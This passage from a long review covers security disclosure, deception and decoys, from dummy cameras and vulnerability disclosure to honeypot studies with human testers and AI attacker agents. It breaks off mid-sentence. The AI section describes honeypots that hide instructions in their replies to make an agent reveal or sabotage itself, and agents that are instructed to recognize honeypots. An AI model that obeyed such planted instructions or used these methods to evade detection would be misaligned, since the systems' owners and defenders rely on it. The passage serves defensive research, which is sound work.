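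Only the defender's budget limits how many fakes she can use, because this attacker never suspects one. By contrast, a burglar who knows that dummy cameras exist will wonder whether a camera is real.

### How many fakes a mix can bear

Pawlick and Zhu's condition for deterrence can be adapted to find how many dummies the defender can use before such a burglar stops being deterred. Suppose he sees a camera at every site, and a share *f* of the cameras are dummies he can't recognize. He expects to gain *G* from breaking in behind a dummy and to lose *L* from trying it behind a real camera. He stays away as long as *fG* is less than (1 − *f*)*L*, so the share of dummies must stay below

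*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the cameras work like the guard in the guarded-site example, *G* is 2 and *L* is 1, so fewer than a third can be dummies. If real cameras also led to punishment that reduced the attacker's payoff by another 5 on average, *L* would be 6 and the limit would rise to three-quarters. Fakes therefore depend on real cameras being bad for the attacker, and when real ones do him little harm, even a few dummies are enough to stop the cameras from deterring him.

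With a dummy share of just under a third, an owner of many such sites pays about 1.33 per site, the same as a defender who announces the odds of protection and hides the schedule. Like the hidden schedule, the dummies keep the burglar from knowing which sites are guarded, even if he knows how common dummies are.

A free dummy camera saves the owner the 2 she would pay for real protection, but she loses 5 if the attacker recognizes it and breaks in. Dummies are therefore worth using only if he recognizes fewer than 40% of them. Each one he recognizes makes the remaining cameras more credible, but this does little to offset the 5 she loses at each exposed site.

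Separate owners would find it harder to sustain the mix of real and dummy cameras. As long as burglars stay away, each owner can save 2 by replacing a real camera with a dummy and relying on everyone else's. If many do so, the burglars return. When each site has its own burglar, the result is the same as with hidden guards and no commitment, and every owner loses 3.33 a night.

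## Disclosure that also reaches people who can fix weaknesses

If people learn that a security camera is a dummy, a burglar may break in, but an insurer can demand a real camera. In the models so far, the attacker is usually the only one who receives information from the defender. Public information also reaches owners, engineers, legislators and customers, some of whom can repair a weakness, pay for the repair or insist on it.

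Suppose a site has a broken lock, and the defender loses 10 if an attack succeeds. The attacker will attack only if he knows about the lock, and he will then succeed half the time. If there is a 30% chance that he knows and the defender says nothing, she expects to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5. If she announces the problem, he is certain to know, so the announcement reduces her expected loss only if it leads to a repair that cuts his chance of success below 15%. If he was already 80% likely to know, she expects to lose 4 by staying silent, and a repair that cuts his chance of success below 40% is enough.

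A defender who can fix a weakness herself should do so without publicizing it. Disclosure is useful when someone else has to find the weakness, pay for the repair or push a reluctant owner into making it.

### Three kinds of sensitive information

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish three kinds:

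- **Organizational information** helps the government predict how terrorists operate, but can also show terrorists their own weaknesses. An example is the US Defense Department's collection of more than a million documents captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere.
- **General information** can lead people to weaknesses that nobody has identified yet. In 2003 a doctoral student, Sean Gorman, used public information to map the US fiber-optic network and found its choke points.
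- **Target-specific information** reveals weaknesses the government already knows about, such as gaps in the defenses of nuclear power plants.

Their rule is to release organizational information whenever society can make better use of it than the terrorists can. They think this is usually so, since many independent analysts would study the documents, compared with a handful of militant writers. A list of foiled plots is a harder case. Each group sees only its own failures, so it could learn a great deal from a full list. But without one, researchers can't tell whether a quiet period reflects good policing or the terrorists' own decisions.

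### When both sides are still searching

Shapiro and Siegel model the release of general information as a race. The government decides once, at the start, how much to release. In each period after that, it looks for weaknesses to defend and the terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. More information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep looking may find a better target, but they have to support operatives in the field, and the government gains time to defend whatever they would have attacked. Eventually the terrorists stop looking and attack the best target they have found.

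The result depends on who searches faster. If the government is much faster, a long search isn't worthwhile for the terrorists, so they attack early and seldom hit the most valuable targets. If the terrorists are much faster, releasing any information does harm.

A simplified version shows how releasing information can reduce danger even though it helps the enemy. Suppose the government has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw within a year and the terrorists have a 10% chance. The flaw is dangerous if the terrorists find it and the government does not, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The government then publishes data that double the terrorists' chance to 20%. If outside researchers use the data to raise the government's chance to 70%, the danger falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If they raise it only to 40%, the danger rises to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Publishing reduces the danger only if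 the government's chance rises above 60%.

Shapiro and Siegel believe that governments nearly always have the advantage, and they give a case where openness helped. Two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used published data on fingerprint readers to study the system that screens visitors to the United States. They found that terrorists could evade the system by degrading their fingerprints, and that scanning more fingers of people with poor prints would improve its performance, even against terrorists who knew how it worked. The government began adopting a version of this fix.

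Published information can also help attackers. A chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a formula in a chemistry magazine. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging a group's research ability by its size and by whether it has a safe haven. The Weather Underground, a small American group of the 1970s, could do almost no research, while al-Qaeda assigned people to do research in Afghanistan in the 1990s.

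### When the government already knows the weakness

In their model of target-specific information, the government decides what to reveal about each site and how to spread its guards, and the terrorists then attack the site that offers them the most. Revealing a site's weakness makes terrorists more likely to know about the site, but it can also lead to better defenses there. Officials may suffer politically if terrorists strike a site that the government has publicized. In the broken-lock example, if blame added 2 to the defender's loss, a repair would have to cut the attacker's chance of success below 0.33, instead of 0.4, for disclosure to help the defender.

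Disclosing a weakness therefore reduces harm when terrorists probably know about it already and disclosure would greatly improve protection. Shapiro and Siegel would keep quiet about an explosive that airport detection swabs routinely missed, because terrorists would need a lot of research to find that gap. They would be more open about dangerous chemicals that travel by rail near the US Capitol, since the tank cars carry warning labels.

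With several sites, the government also has to allow for attacks shifting from one site to another. Shapiro and Siegel derive a threshold for each site, and the government discloses the site's weakness if the probability that terrorists already know about it exceeds that threshold. They assume that posting guards does not itself reveal a weakness, so their model leaves out the problem that leads Powell's defender to pool.

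They also find that a larger security budget strengthens the case for openness if the information helps the government spend the money better. For example, publishing the genome of a disease could help a terrorist, but it could also speed up vaccine development and free money now spent on stockpiling drugs.

Much of the gain from disclosure comes from pressure on private owners. The owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for rebuilding it after an attack, but probably not for all the neighbors' medical care, so she spends too little on security. Electricity companies likewise kept no spares for many large custom-built transformers, which could take months to replace. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry and the Department of Homeland Security became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles drew attention to the problem.

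### Telling only the people who need to know

The obvious compromise is to inform only the people who can help. Shapiro and Siegel think this works better for known weaknesses, where the government can contact the owner directly, than for general information, where it may not know whose help it needs. For example, the managers of the fingerprint system had never considered the trick that Wein and Baveja discovered, so they had no reason to send their data to anyone who might look for it.

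Even a fully informed owner may refuse to pay for stronger defenses. In 2003 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that power plants must be able to repel. The commission left out certain weapons listed as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. Public reports by congressional auditors later helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

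*Protecting Sensitive Information* takes the opposite view, that researchers publish too many risk assessments and imaginative attack scenarios. It recommends self-restraint instead of formal restrictions on speech. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a scenario that nobody can use to improve a defense would also fail Shapiro and Siegel's test.

### What security officials thought

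US agencies became more secretive after the September 11 attacks. To find out whether officials had weighed the costs and benefits, Shapiro and Siegel emailed a survey to 510 alumni of a homeland security program at the Naval Postgraduate School. They received 186 replies, or 36% (the paper says 38%). Of the respondents, 36% worked for the federal government, 24% for states, 34% for local governments and 6% for private firms.

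Two-thirds said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000. But 60% thought that changes in information control had made society no safer from terrorism, or less safe. Nearly all (97%) said that governments were spending more on protection, and 79% said that terrorists knew more about potential US targets. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, higher spending on protection and greater terrorist knowledge both favor openness.

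When asked how they would decide whether to release information about a weakness, 91% of respondents gave at least a little weight to the chance that independent analysts might help reduce it. Respondents also considered the political risk: 53% thought a backlash was "very likely" if terrorists struck a target after such a release, and 40% gave that prospect a lot of weight. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that officials either were not weighing the decision properly or were putting political risk ahead of security.

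The survey is better evidence about how officials make decisions than about whether secrecy works. It recorded respondents' impressions, and the 60% combines people who saw no effect with people who saw harm. The respondents had also chosen to pursue further professional education, so they may think about these questions more carefully than their colleagues.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security has an older rule about which secrets a defender can safely rely on. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

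A cipher that replaces letters with consecutive numbers fails this test. Its key is the number that stands for A, and anyone who knows the method can try all 26 possibilities. The widely used RSA cipher passes, as far as anyone has shown publicly, because its keys are too long to guess even though its method is public. The randomized checkpoints at Los Angeles airport apply the same idea, and their key is the day's random draw. A key is also easy to replace if it leaks, which is rarely true of a whole design.

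The principle concerns what a designer should assume about the attacker, and she can follow it without publishing anything. People often confuse it with the claim that defenders should publish everything, but she must keep the key secret in any case. The argument for publishing the design is a separate one, that outsiders will find mistakes she has missed.

*Communications of the ACM* uses Clipper, a US encryption standard meant to let law enforcement monitor communications, to illustrate the danger of relying on a hidden design. The designers restricted access to the system, but in 1994 Matt Blaze found a flaw that let people evade the monitoring. The case shows that restricting access does not prevent discovery, though it can't show how much sooner an open review would have found the flaw.

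### When hiding a defense works

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both could be right. Swire, a law professor, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open-source software | Information already in the public domain |
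| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing, where both effects are large | Military secrets |

An army can tell its own troops about a problem and order them to fix it, so publishing the problem adds little. A software company may have millions of customers that it cannot contact privately or order to act.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they would have learned anyway. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against people who come often, survive to learn where it is and tell their friends, unless the owner keeps digging new pits in different places.

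Another of Swire's examples lets us quantify these conditions. A program has twelve routes by which a hacker could tamper with it, and eleven are traps that permanently freeze that copy. A hacker with one copy who picks a route at random succeeds one time in twelve. With twelve copies he can try every route and is certain to succeed, and so are twelve hackers with one copy each if they share their results. If the designer could move the open route after every attempt, the hackers would learn nothing useful from their failures, but there would still be a 65% chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. Changing a defense quickly therefore helps much more when attempts are hard to repeat.

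A burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Swire therefore thinks secrecy lasts longer for surveillance than for traps, as long as the defender doesn't publish the pictures.

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that a defender can't easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and will make bad decisions if she guesses too low. Swire agreed that making this estimate was often hard. Aitel (2004), who worked at a security company, made a more basic criticism on a mailing list. He argued that a hacker usually looks for flaws in his own copy of a program, which he can reset as often as he likes, so counting attacks on real systems misses most of what he learns. Swire replied that some programs run only on other people's computers. Aitel accepted that this was true of web applications, but thought there were very few other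 cases.

### How vendors and attackers respond

Software provides the best data on disclosure because researchers can date the announcement of a flaw, the vendor's patch and the first attacks. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied flaws recorded between 2001 and 2003 and estimated that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But a plot of their data in The Shape of Code (2016) showed that the raw comparison did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The publicly disclosed and privately reported flaws may not be comparable. If people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, private reporting will look faster even if publicity would have sped up the repair of any given flaw.

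Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. A patch also discloses the flaw, because an attacker can compare the program before and after to see what changed.

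*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure with more limited forms. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, made attacks spread faster and exposed more of the target systems. According to a summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attacks came earlier and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner. Earlier attacks are likely to do more damage because fewer customers have installed the patch.

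Many customers are slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a 15-month analysis in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the months.

### Waiting for the fix

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes only once there is a fix. Dark Reading's *Coordinated disclosure bug bounties help speed patches* traces an early version to 2000, when the security researcher Jeff Forristal drafted RFPolicy. The policy gave the vendor time to repair a flaw, but let whoever found it publish if the vendor stopped giving regular updates or took unreasonably long. AI developers have adapted the practice in programs for reporting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

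A rough calculation shows why both parts of the bargain matter. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to fix a flaw after a private report and 24 days under public pressure, a ratio in line with the estimate by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. Attackers who have found the flaw on their own do 1 unit of damage a day, and publication raises this to 10. Waiting for the fix then leads to 60 units of damage, while publishing at once leads to 240. But if so many attackers already know about the flaw that publication only doubles the daily damage, publishing at once leads to 48 units and is the better choice. Even when publication raises the damage tenfold, publishing at once is better if the vendor would otherwise leave the flaw open for more than 240 days, and the threat to publish gives the vendor a reason to fix it sooner.

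Coordination is harder when several vendors' products share a flaw. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied such flaws and found median gaps of 35 days to more than a year between the first and last patches. Customers of the slowest vendor spend that time exposed to anyone who has studied the first patch.

The bargain also depends on how long attackers need to turn published information into an attack. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports one case in which honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet network product within six days of the release of sample attack code. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* argues that AI is now shortening such delays, because a model can do much of the laboratory setup and debugging that an inexperienced attacker once had to do before using a published technique. Defenders could use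 that time to prepare. This argument is a judgment drawn from security practice, so it does not establish how many days defenders have lost.

Even a few days' difference in how long attackers need would matter. If half of the remaining customers install a patch each week, 55% are still exposed after six days, compared with 91% after one day. If AI can work out the technical details from the patch itself, withholding them after the patch comes out becomes less useful, and getting the patch installed quickly becomes more important.

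## Experiments with human and AI attackers

The models assume that attackers weigh the odds that a warning is true or that a target is a decoy. Researchers have tested this by paying members of the public and professional hackers to play the attacker. More recently, they have had AI agents attack test networks that contain decoys.

### Warnings that are false half the time

*Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) tested the scheme by Xu and colleagues that underlies the airline captain's partly false announcements. In the paper's Insider Attack Game, the player is an employee trying to steal data from six company computers. Two analysts can each monitor one computer. For every computer, the player sees the reward for a theft, the penalty for being caught and the probability that an analyst is monitoring it.

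The player picks a computer and may then see a warning that an analyst is monitoring it. The player either attacks or withdraws for zero points. The computer is monitored on a third of turns on average, and the warning always appears on those turns. It also appears on half of the remaining turns, or another third of the total, so half of all warnings are false. At that rate, attacking after a warning gains nothing on average, so a rational player is supposed to withdraw and to attack only on the 33% of turns without a warning.

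A hundred people played four rounds of 25 turns each. They attacked on almost 80% of all turns and on more than 70% of turns with a warning.

This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks, because a player who ignored every warning could expect the same score as one who obeyed them all. The 33% prediction depends on attackers breaking ties in the defender's favor, and most of these players did not. In the airline example, announcements raised the defender's expected payoff from −0.65 to −0.2. If 70% of attackers carried on after an announcement, her payoff would be about −0.52, less than a third of the gain. She could make it a losing choice to carry on by having the captain of an unguarded flight bluff 7 times in 11 instead of 9 in 11. If attackers then obeyed the announcements, her payoff would be −0.4.

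### Why people call the bluff

Cranford and colleagues explain the attacks by how players remember past turns. Their computer model of a player estimates the result of an attack by averaging the results of similar past turns, with more weight on recent and frequent ones. A player who has called a bluff and won therefore expects to win again. The model also stores the prediction made before each turn, because people tend to remember what they expected as well as what happened. Someone who expected to gain 3 points but lost 5 then has two memories that average −1, so the loss only partly corrects their optimism. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the model came close to the human attack rates and reproduced many of their changes from turn to turn.

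Cranford and colleagues tested whether a run of true warnings would restore trust lost to false ones, using another 99 people. Everyone began with ten turns of truthful warnings. After every ten turns, the program checked the player's record and chose either more truthful turns or a return to bluffing. Players attacked less often, but the defender's losses barely fell, because a defender who never bluffs leaves every unmonitored computer open to a safe attack.

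About 56% of these players behaved as the model predicted. The other 44% attacked on at least 95% of turns, even though the program gave them almost only truthful warnings. An attack after a truthful warning always loses, so a tie cannot explain their behavior. Nearly 23% of this second group reported afterwards that they had ignored the warnings, while nobody in the first group did.

Players earned $1 plus a cent per point, up to $5.50. The heaviest penalty was 10 points, or ten cents, so they had little reason to work out what a warning meant.

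In the original warning scheme, a player who sees no warning knows that an attack is safe. *Design of Dynamic and Personalized Deception* (Gonzalez, 2019) describes three schemes that sometimes give no warning even when an analyst is watching, and all three worked better for the defender than the original in the Insider Attack Game. Players obeyed warnings more often when they saw fewer of them, but a defender who warned too seldom would lose this benefit to attacks made without a warning. Even the original scheme was better for the defender than sending no signals.

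### Telling professionals about decoys

Players in the Insider Attack Game could see the odds, but a real intruder may know only that a network might contain decoys. Ferguson-Walter, a US government researcher, has studied how much difference that knowledge makes. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which the same three professional testers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

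1. The first time, they did not know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attempted break-ins. When these failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools.
2. The second time, they knew that there were decoys. They became more cautious and avoided machines running Windows XP, but were no better at identifying decoys.
3. The third time, the researchers told them that there were decoys when there were none. They spent a lot of time hunting for decoys, confidently picked out real machines as fakes, and never concluded that the network had no decoys.
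4. The fourth time, they had the decoy system's user guide. They still found decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert and avoided detection by using slower, older methods.

The pilot had one team and no control group, so it could only suggest what to test. In the much larger Tularosa study that followed, 123 professional testers each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. The researchers randomly assigned the testers to four groups. Two groups also had 50 decoys on their network, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. The instructions for one group with decoys and one without included the sentence "There may be deception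 on the network."

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts from a common Windows attack on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Testers reported significantly fewer break-ins when decoys were present, and they sent 25% less data to real machines. All of them set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. The difference in copied files narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the effect comes from having twice as many machines to search, but decoys also work this way outside the laboratory.

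### Whether the warning spoiled the decoys

Among testers facing decoys, those who had read the warning aimed the most popular attack program at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who had not. They touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Ferguson-Walter adds that they misidentified 45% more machines. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned testers.

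Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys and a warning together had the greatest effect, and that deception may work better when attackers know about it. The results show that a vague warning did not ruin these decoys, but it is less certain that the warning made them better at protecting real machines. On the Windows attack and on the use of a stolen administrator account, the significant differences were between testers who had both decoys and a warning and testers who had neither, so they do not show what the warning added. The paper also omits comparisons that were not significant, and it treats both more attacks on decoys and fewer logins as good for the defender. Fewer logins could instead mean that warned testers were warier of decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reject that reading because these testers kept setting off decoy alerts all day.

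A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. The average number of reported break-ins was lower, 4.8 compared with 8.4, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Some testers blamed deception that wasn't there, and one complained of "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that an attacker might mistake for a trap.

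The study could not measure deterrence because the testers were assigned to attack this network and could not move on to another, as an intruder might after hearing about decoys. There were also no live defenders and no penalty for making noise, which may be why warned testers rushed in. The testers had only one day, while more than half reported that their usual jobs last a week or more. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys, but a patient intruder might do better.

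A separate experiment, the Moonraker study, used deception built into individual computers. Ferguson-Walter reports that significantly fewer participants completed the task when the deception was present, and that those who did took longer. None of the participants knew about the deception, so the study supports using it but did not test the effect of announcing it.

### Exploiting attackers' biases

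The Tularosa testers tended to retry failed attacks, which suggested that defenders could exploit attackers' errors of judgment directly. In 2023 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began *ReSCIND*, a 45-month program on this idea. According to IARPA's page on the program, it has produced more than 20 studies with human subjects.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 61 skilled participants spent two days attacking a simulated small business. Thirteen of its 38 machines formed the only route to the most valuable data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted lures along this route. One was a note, supposedly left by an earlier attacker, that offered passwords as a quick but risky alternative to a slower method. It was meant to exploit the fear of losing time.

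In the second round of the experiment, participants who faced lures aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8% for participants without lures. They also set off more alerts. The lures' effect on how far participants got was only just significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of twelve stages. Several individual lures had no clear effect. The groups took part in different months.

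Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, tested a simpler lure at hacking contests in Bangkok and Turin. They filled a website's logs with mentions of a page that had no vulnerability, expecting contestants to attack it first. The logs had no significant effect on which page people tried first, but in one of the two challenges they affected how long people stayed. Contestants in Bangkok spent an average of 31 seconds on the safe page instead of 10, and those in Turin spent 6 seconds on the vulnerable page instead of 17. Hitaj and colleagues call their results "slightly contradictory". The contestants were also competing for gift cards over about two hours, which makes them a poor model of intruders who can wait for months.

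Beltz and colleagues expect lures of this kind to lose less of their effect than honeypots do once attackers know about them, because the lures work below conscious awareness. Neither experiment tested this by telling some participants about the lures.

### Decoys against AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can scan a network, read the results and choose its next step. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates the first honeypots designed for AI attackers to late 2024. These hid instructions in their replies to make an agent reveal or sabotage itself, but developers increasingly train models to resist this trick. Later designs rely on fake files, services and responses.

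The effect of decoys on AI attackers varies with the decoys' design. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems. AgentSnare leads agents along a trail of clues to a fake machine, and its designers reported no successful attack on the real target in 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. AgentTrap places fake entry points beside the vulnerable one and reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

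An agent that has found a real weakness may have no reason to explore further. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model access to a test server that leaked a genuine password-like key. In both sessions with decoys, the model used the leaked key, took the records in six steps and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Defense | Agent stole the records | Server cut the agent off |
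|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, and the fake key added detection. With no thefts left to prevent, the comparison could not show whether the fake key would have prevented any. Both models were also far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

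In one session of a further test, a legitimate AI agent took the fake key although it already had the correct one, and the server cut it off as if it were an intruder. Ghifiardi therefore recommends short, reversible penalties for clients that take bait.

Agents can also learn to recognize decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared agents that differed only in their instructions, using three models and 1,544 attack reports. Agents whose instructions explained the signs of a honeypot correctly identified 97% of honeypots, compared with 19% for agents without that explanation. The informed agents mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the uninformed agents had the evidence but did not interpret it as deception.

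A recognition rate of 97% is well above the roughly 84% at which decoys stopped being worth buying in the earlier model with budgets of 10. Agents can also use imperfect suspicions to decide which machines to spend their limited budget on. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied this strategy in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, using a mixture of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines.

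The explanation in Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment resembles the user guide in the human pilot much more than the single sentence in the Tularosa study. The user guide helped the human team avoid detection, whereas the sentence led testers to search for decoys that they mostly failed to identify. A defender can therefore announce that a network may contain decoys at much less risk than she can reveal how they behave. She may not be able to keep their behavior secret, though, because researchers publish the signs that identify common honeypots, and many honeypots are outdated. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey of 7,605 honeypots, which found that 27% had not been updated for at least 31 months.

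## Field studies of publicity for crime prevention

In Vancouver, crime in commuter parking lots fell after a bicycle patrol was announced but before it began. Smith, Clarke and Pease (2002), in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, call a fall in crime before a preventive measure takes effect an anticipatory benefit. If the announcement caused the fall in Vancouver, publicity alone deterred some thieves.

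### Falls in crime that come too early

Smith and colleagues searched published evaluations for cases where crime fell before a prevention measure started. They found 142 studies covering 211 sites, but only 52 cases had a clear start date and crime figures detailed enough to show when a fall began. Crime fell early in 22 of the 52, and in seven of those the evaluation offered some reason for it.

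That count is weak evidence by itself, because any drop before the start qualified, however small. When crime figures only fluctuate, they fall from one period to the next about half the time, so chance could produce 26 such drops out of 52.

Smith and colleagues list ten possible explanations. Four are problems with the data:

- A moving average can make a later fall seem to start earlier, though only slightly.
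- Police may over-record crime while they are applying for money to reduce it.
- A project may start just as crime is about to fall for seasonal reasons.
- Crime may regress to the mean. If a district that averages 100 burglaries a quarter gets help because it has just had 130, the next quarter will probably be better whatever anyone does.

In four other explanations, the project itself reduces crime early. Parts of it may begin before the official date, workers installing street lights may also watch the street, planning may teach officers about local crime, and officers may work harder because they want the project to succeed. Only the last two explanations concern what offenders believe. Offenders may think that equipment is working before it is, or publicity and rumor may convince them that there are hidden measures.

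Crime in the English town of Burnley began to fall a month before the first security camera was installed. Most of the decline came with the first few cameras, and the last three-quarters added little. Offenders may have assumed the whole system was already running, but the pattern could also be explained by the first cameras going to the places with the most crime.

A project in Stockton came closer to isolating the effect of publicity, because police began using decoy cars to catch thieves some time before publicizing the decoys. Once the publicity began, vehicle crime fell further, relative to the rest of the police area. Smith and colleagues caution that news of earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable.

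### Publicity in burglary schemes

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, studied 21 government-funded burglary reduction schemes in northern England. A typical scheme covered about 4,000 households and ran for two years from April 1999. The schemes used measures such as better locks, alley gates, property marking and extra policing.

Bowers and Johnson counted almost anything that spread word of a scheme as publicity, including press and radio coverage, leaflets, posters, stickers, public meetings and surveys of residents. Newspapers covered 90% of the schemes, and 12 schemes ran stand-alone publicity campaigns. Publicity aimed directly at offenders, such as Christmas cards, was the least common type.

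The researchers measured timing by counting the publicity events in each quarter from spring 1997 to summer 2001. A poster campaign and a leaflet drop each counted as one event, however many people saw them.

Schemes with formal publicity reduced burglary more than schemes without it, relative to the wider police area. The correlation was 0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the variation between schemes. But it was barely significant, and Bowers and Johnson had tested many other characteristics of the schemes, so the result could be due to chance.

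They also tracked the schemes each quarter, using burglary in the surrounding police district to control for wider trends. Burglary fell when publicity increased or more agencies took part, but spending per household had no significant effect.

Falls in burglary may have partly caused the publicity, because good news can attract press coverage. However, a plot of the averages shows burglary falling one or two quarters after publicity, although this pattern was judged by eye. Better-run schemes may also advertise more, and field researchers rated schemes with stand-alone campaigns higher on nearly every aspect of implementation.

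Stand-alone campaigns cost an average of £17,900, compared with £24,698 for all types of measure. Four of the five most effective schemes had a stand-alone campaign, but so did 12 of the 21 schemes overall. If the campaigns made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least four of the top five had one.

The evidence for an early fall is stronger. Bowers and Johnson added 21 schemes from the Midlands and divided each scheme's burglary rate by the rate in the rest of its police force area, so that seasonal changes shared by both would cancel out. In the quarter before the schemes began, this ratio was significantly lower than its average over the previous seven quarters, and about as low as after they began. It had been fairly stable until then, which makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation.

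It is less clear that publicity caused the fall. Only five of the 21 northern schemes had formal publicity before their official start. Bowers and Johnson think that word of mouth may have contributed elsewhere. One test would be whether burglary fell further in those five schemes than in the other 16, but Bowers and Johnson leave the causes of early falls to future research.

A fall in burglary before a scheme starts lowers the "before" figure in a before-and-after comparison, which makes the scheme look less effective. When Bowers and Johnson credited the early fall to the northern schemes, their estimate of burglaries prevented rose by more than 50%. If something else caused the fall, most of that increase is an error.

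### Why publicity fades and whether repeating it helps

In the criminologist Gloria Laycock's study of property marking, burglary fell in the first year and then began to rise. In June of the second year, national and local media reported the first year's success, and burglary dropped almost to zero for the rest of that year. Laycock attributed this drop to burglars reading the newspaper coverage.

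Publicity about defenses that don't exist can lose its effect as offenders learn from experience. Suppose a leaflet falsely says that new patrols have raised a burglar's chance of arrest from 5% to 10% per break-in, and a burglar starts out 80% sure that the patrols exist. He would need 26 break-ins without an arrest before he thought the leaflet more likely false than true. If the leaflet had claimed a 30% chance of arrest, he would need only five. Larger false claims therefore lose credibility sooner, especially among burglars who tell each other about their break-ins.

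If a publicity message makes only a modest claim, people may stop noticing it before they stop believing it. Bowers and Johnson suggest changing the design or location of posters from time to time. They cite research suggesting that advertising works better in bursts than continuously, and that billboards can have an effect for two weeks after a campaign ends. That research was about commercial advertising and road safety, so the best interval for publicity aimed at burglars is unknown.

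Real enforcement may keep a message believable for longer. Smith and colleagues cite a review by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, which found that crime stayed low after a police crackdown for roughly as long as the crackdown had lasted. They propose testing how seldom police could use decoy cars while continuing to advertise them. They also describe a nearly free tactic in which police announce a fictional operation, benefit from the early fall in crime, and benefit again while offenders assume the operation is continuing. They accept that this would involve lying and argue that it would be justified, but they do not test it.

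### Warning people who shop for cyberattacks

Police can target publicity more precisely online. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to tell people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, evaluated the campaign using records from sensors that pose as the badly configured servers many booters use to amplify their traffic. The sensors record the victim's location, not the attacker's, but Collier and colleagues argue that gamers often attack people in their own country.

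They compared the slopes of the trend lines for attacks on the UK and the US, after scaling both countries to start at 100 in June 2016:

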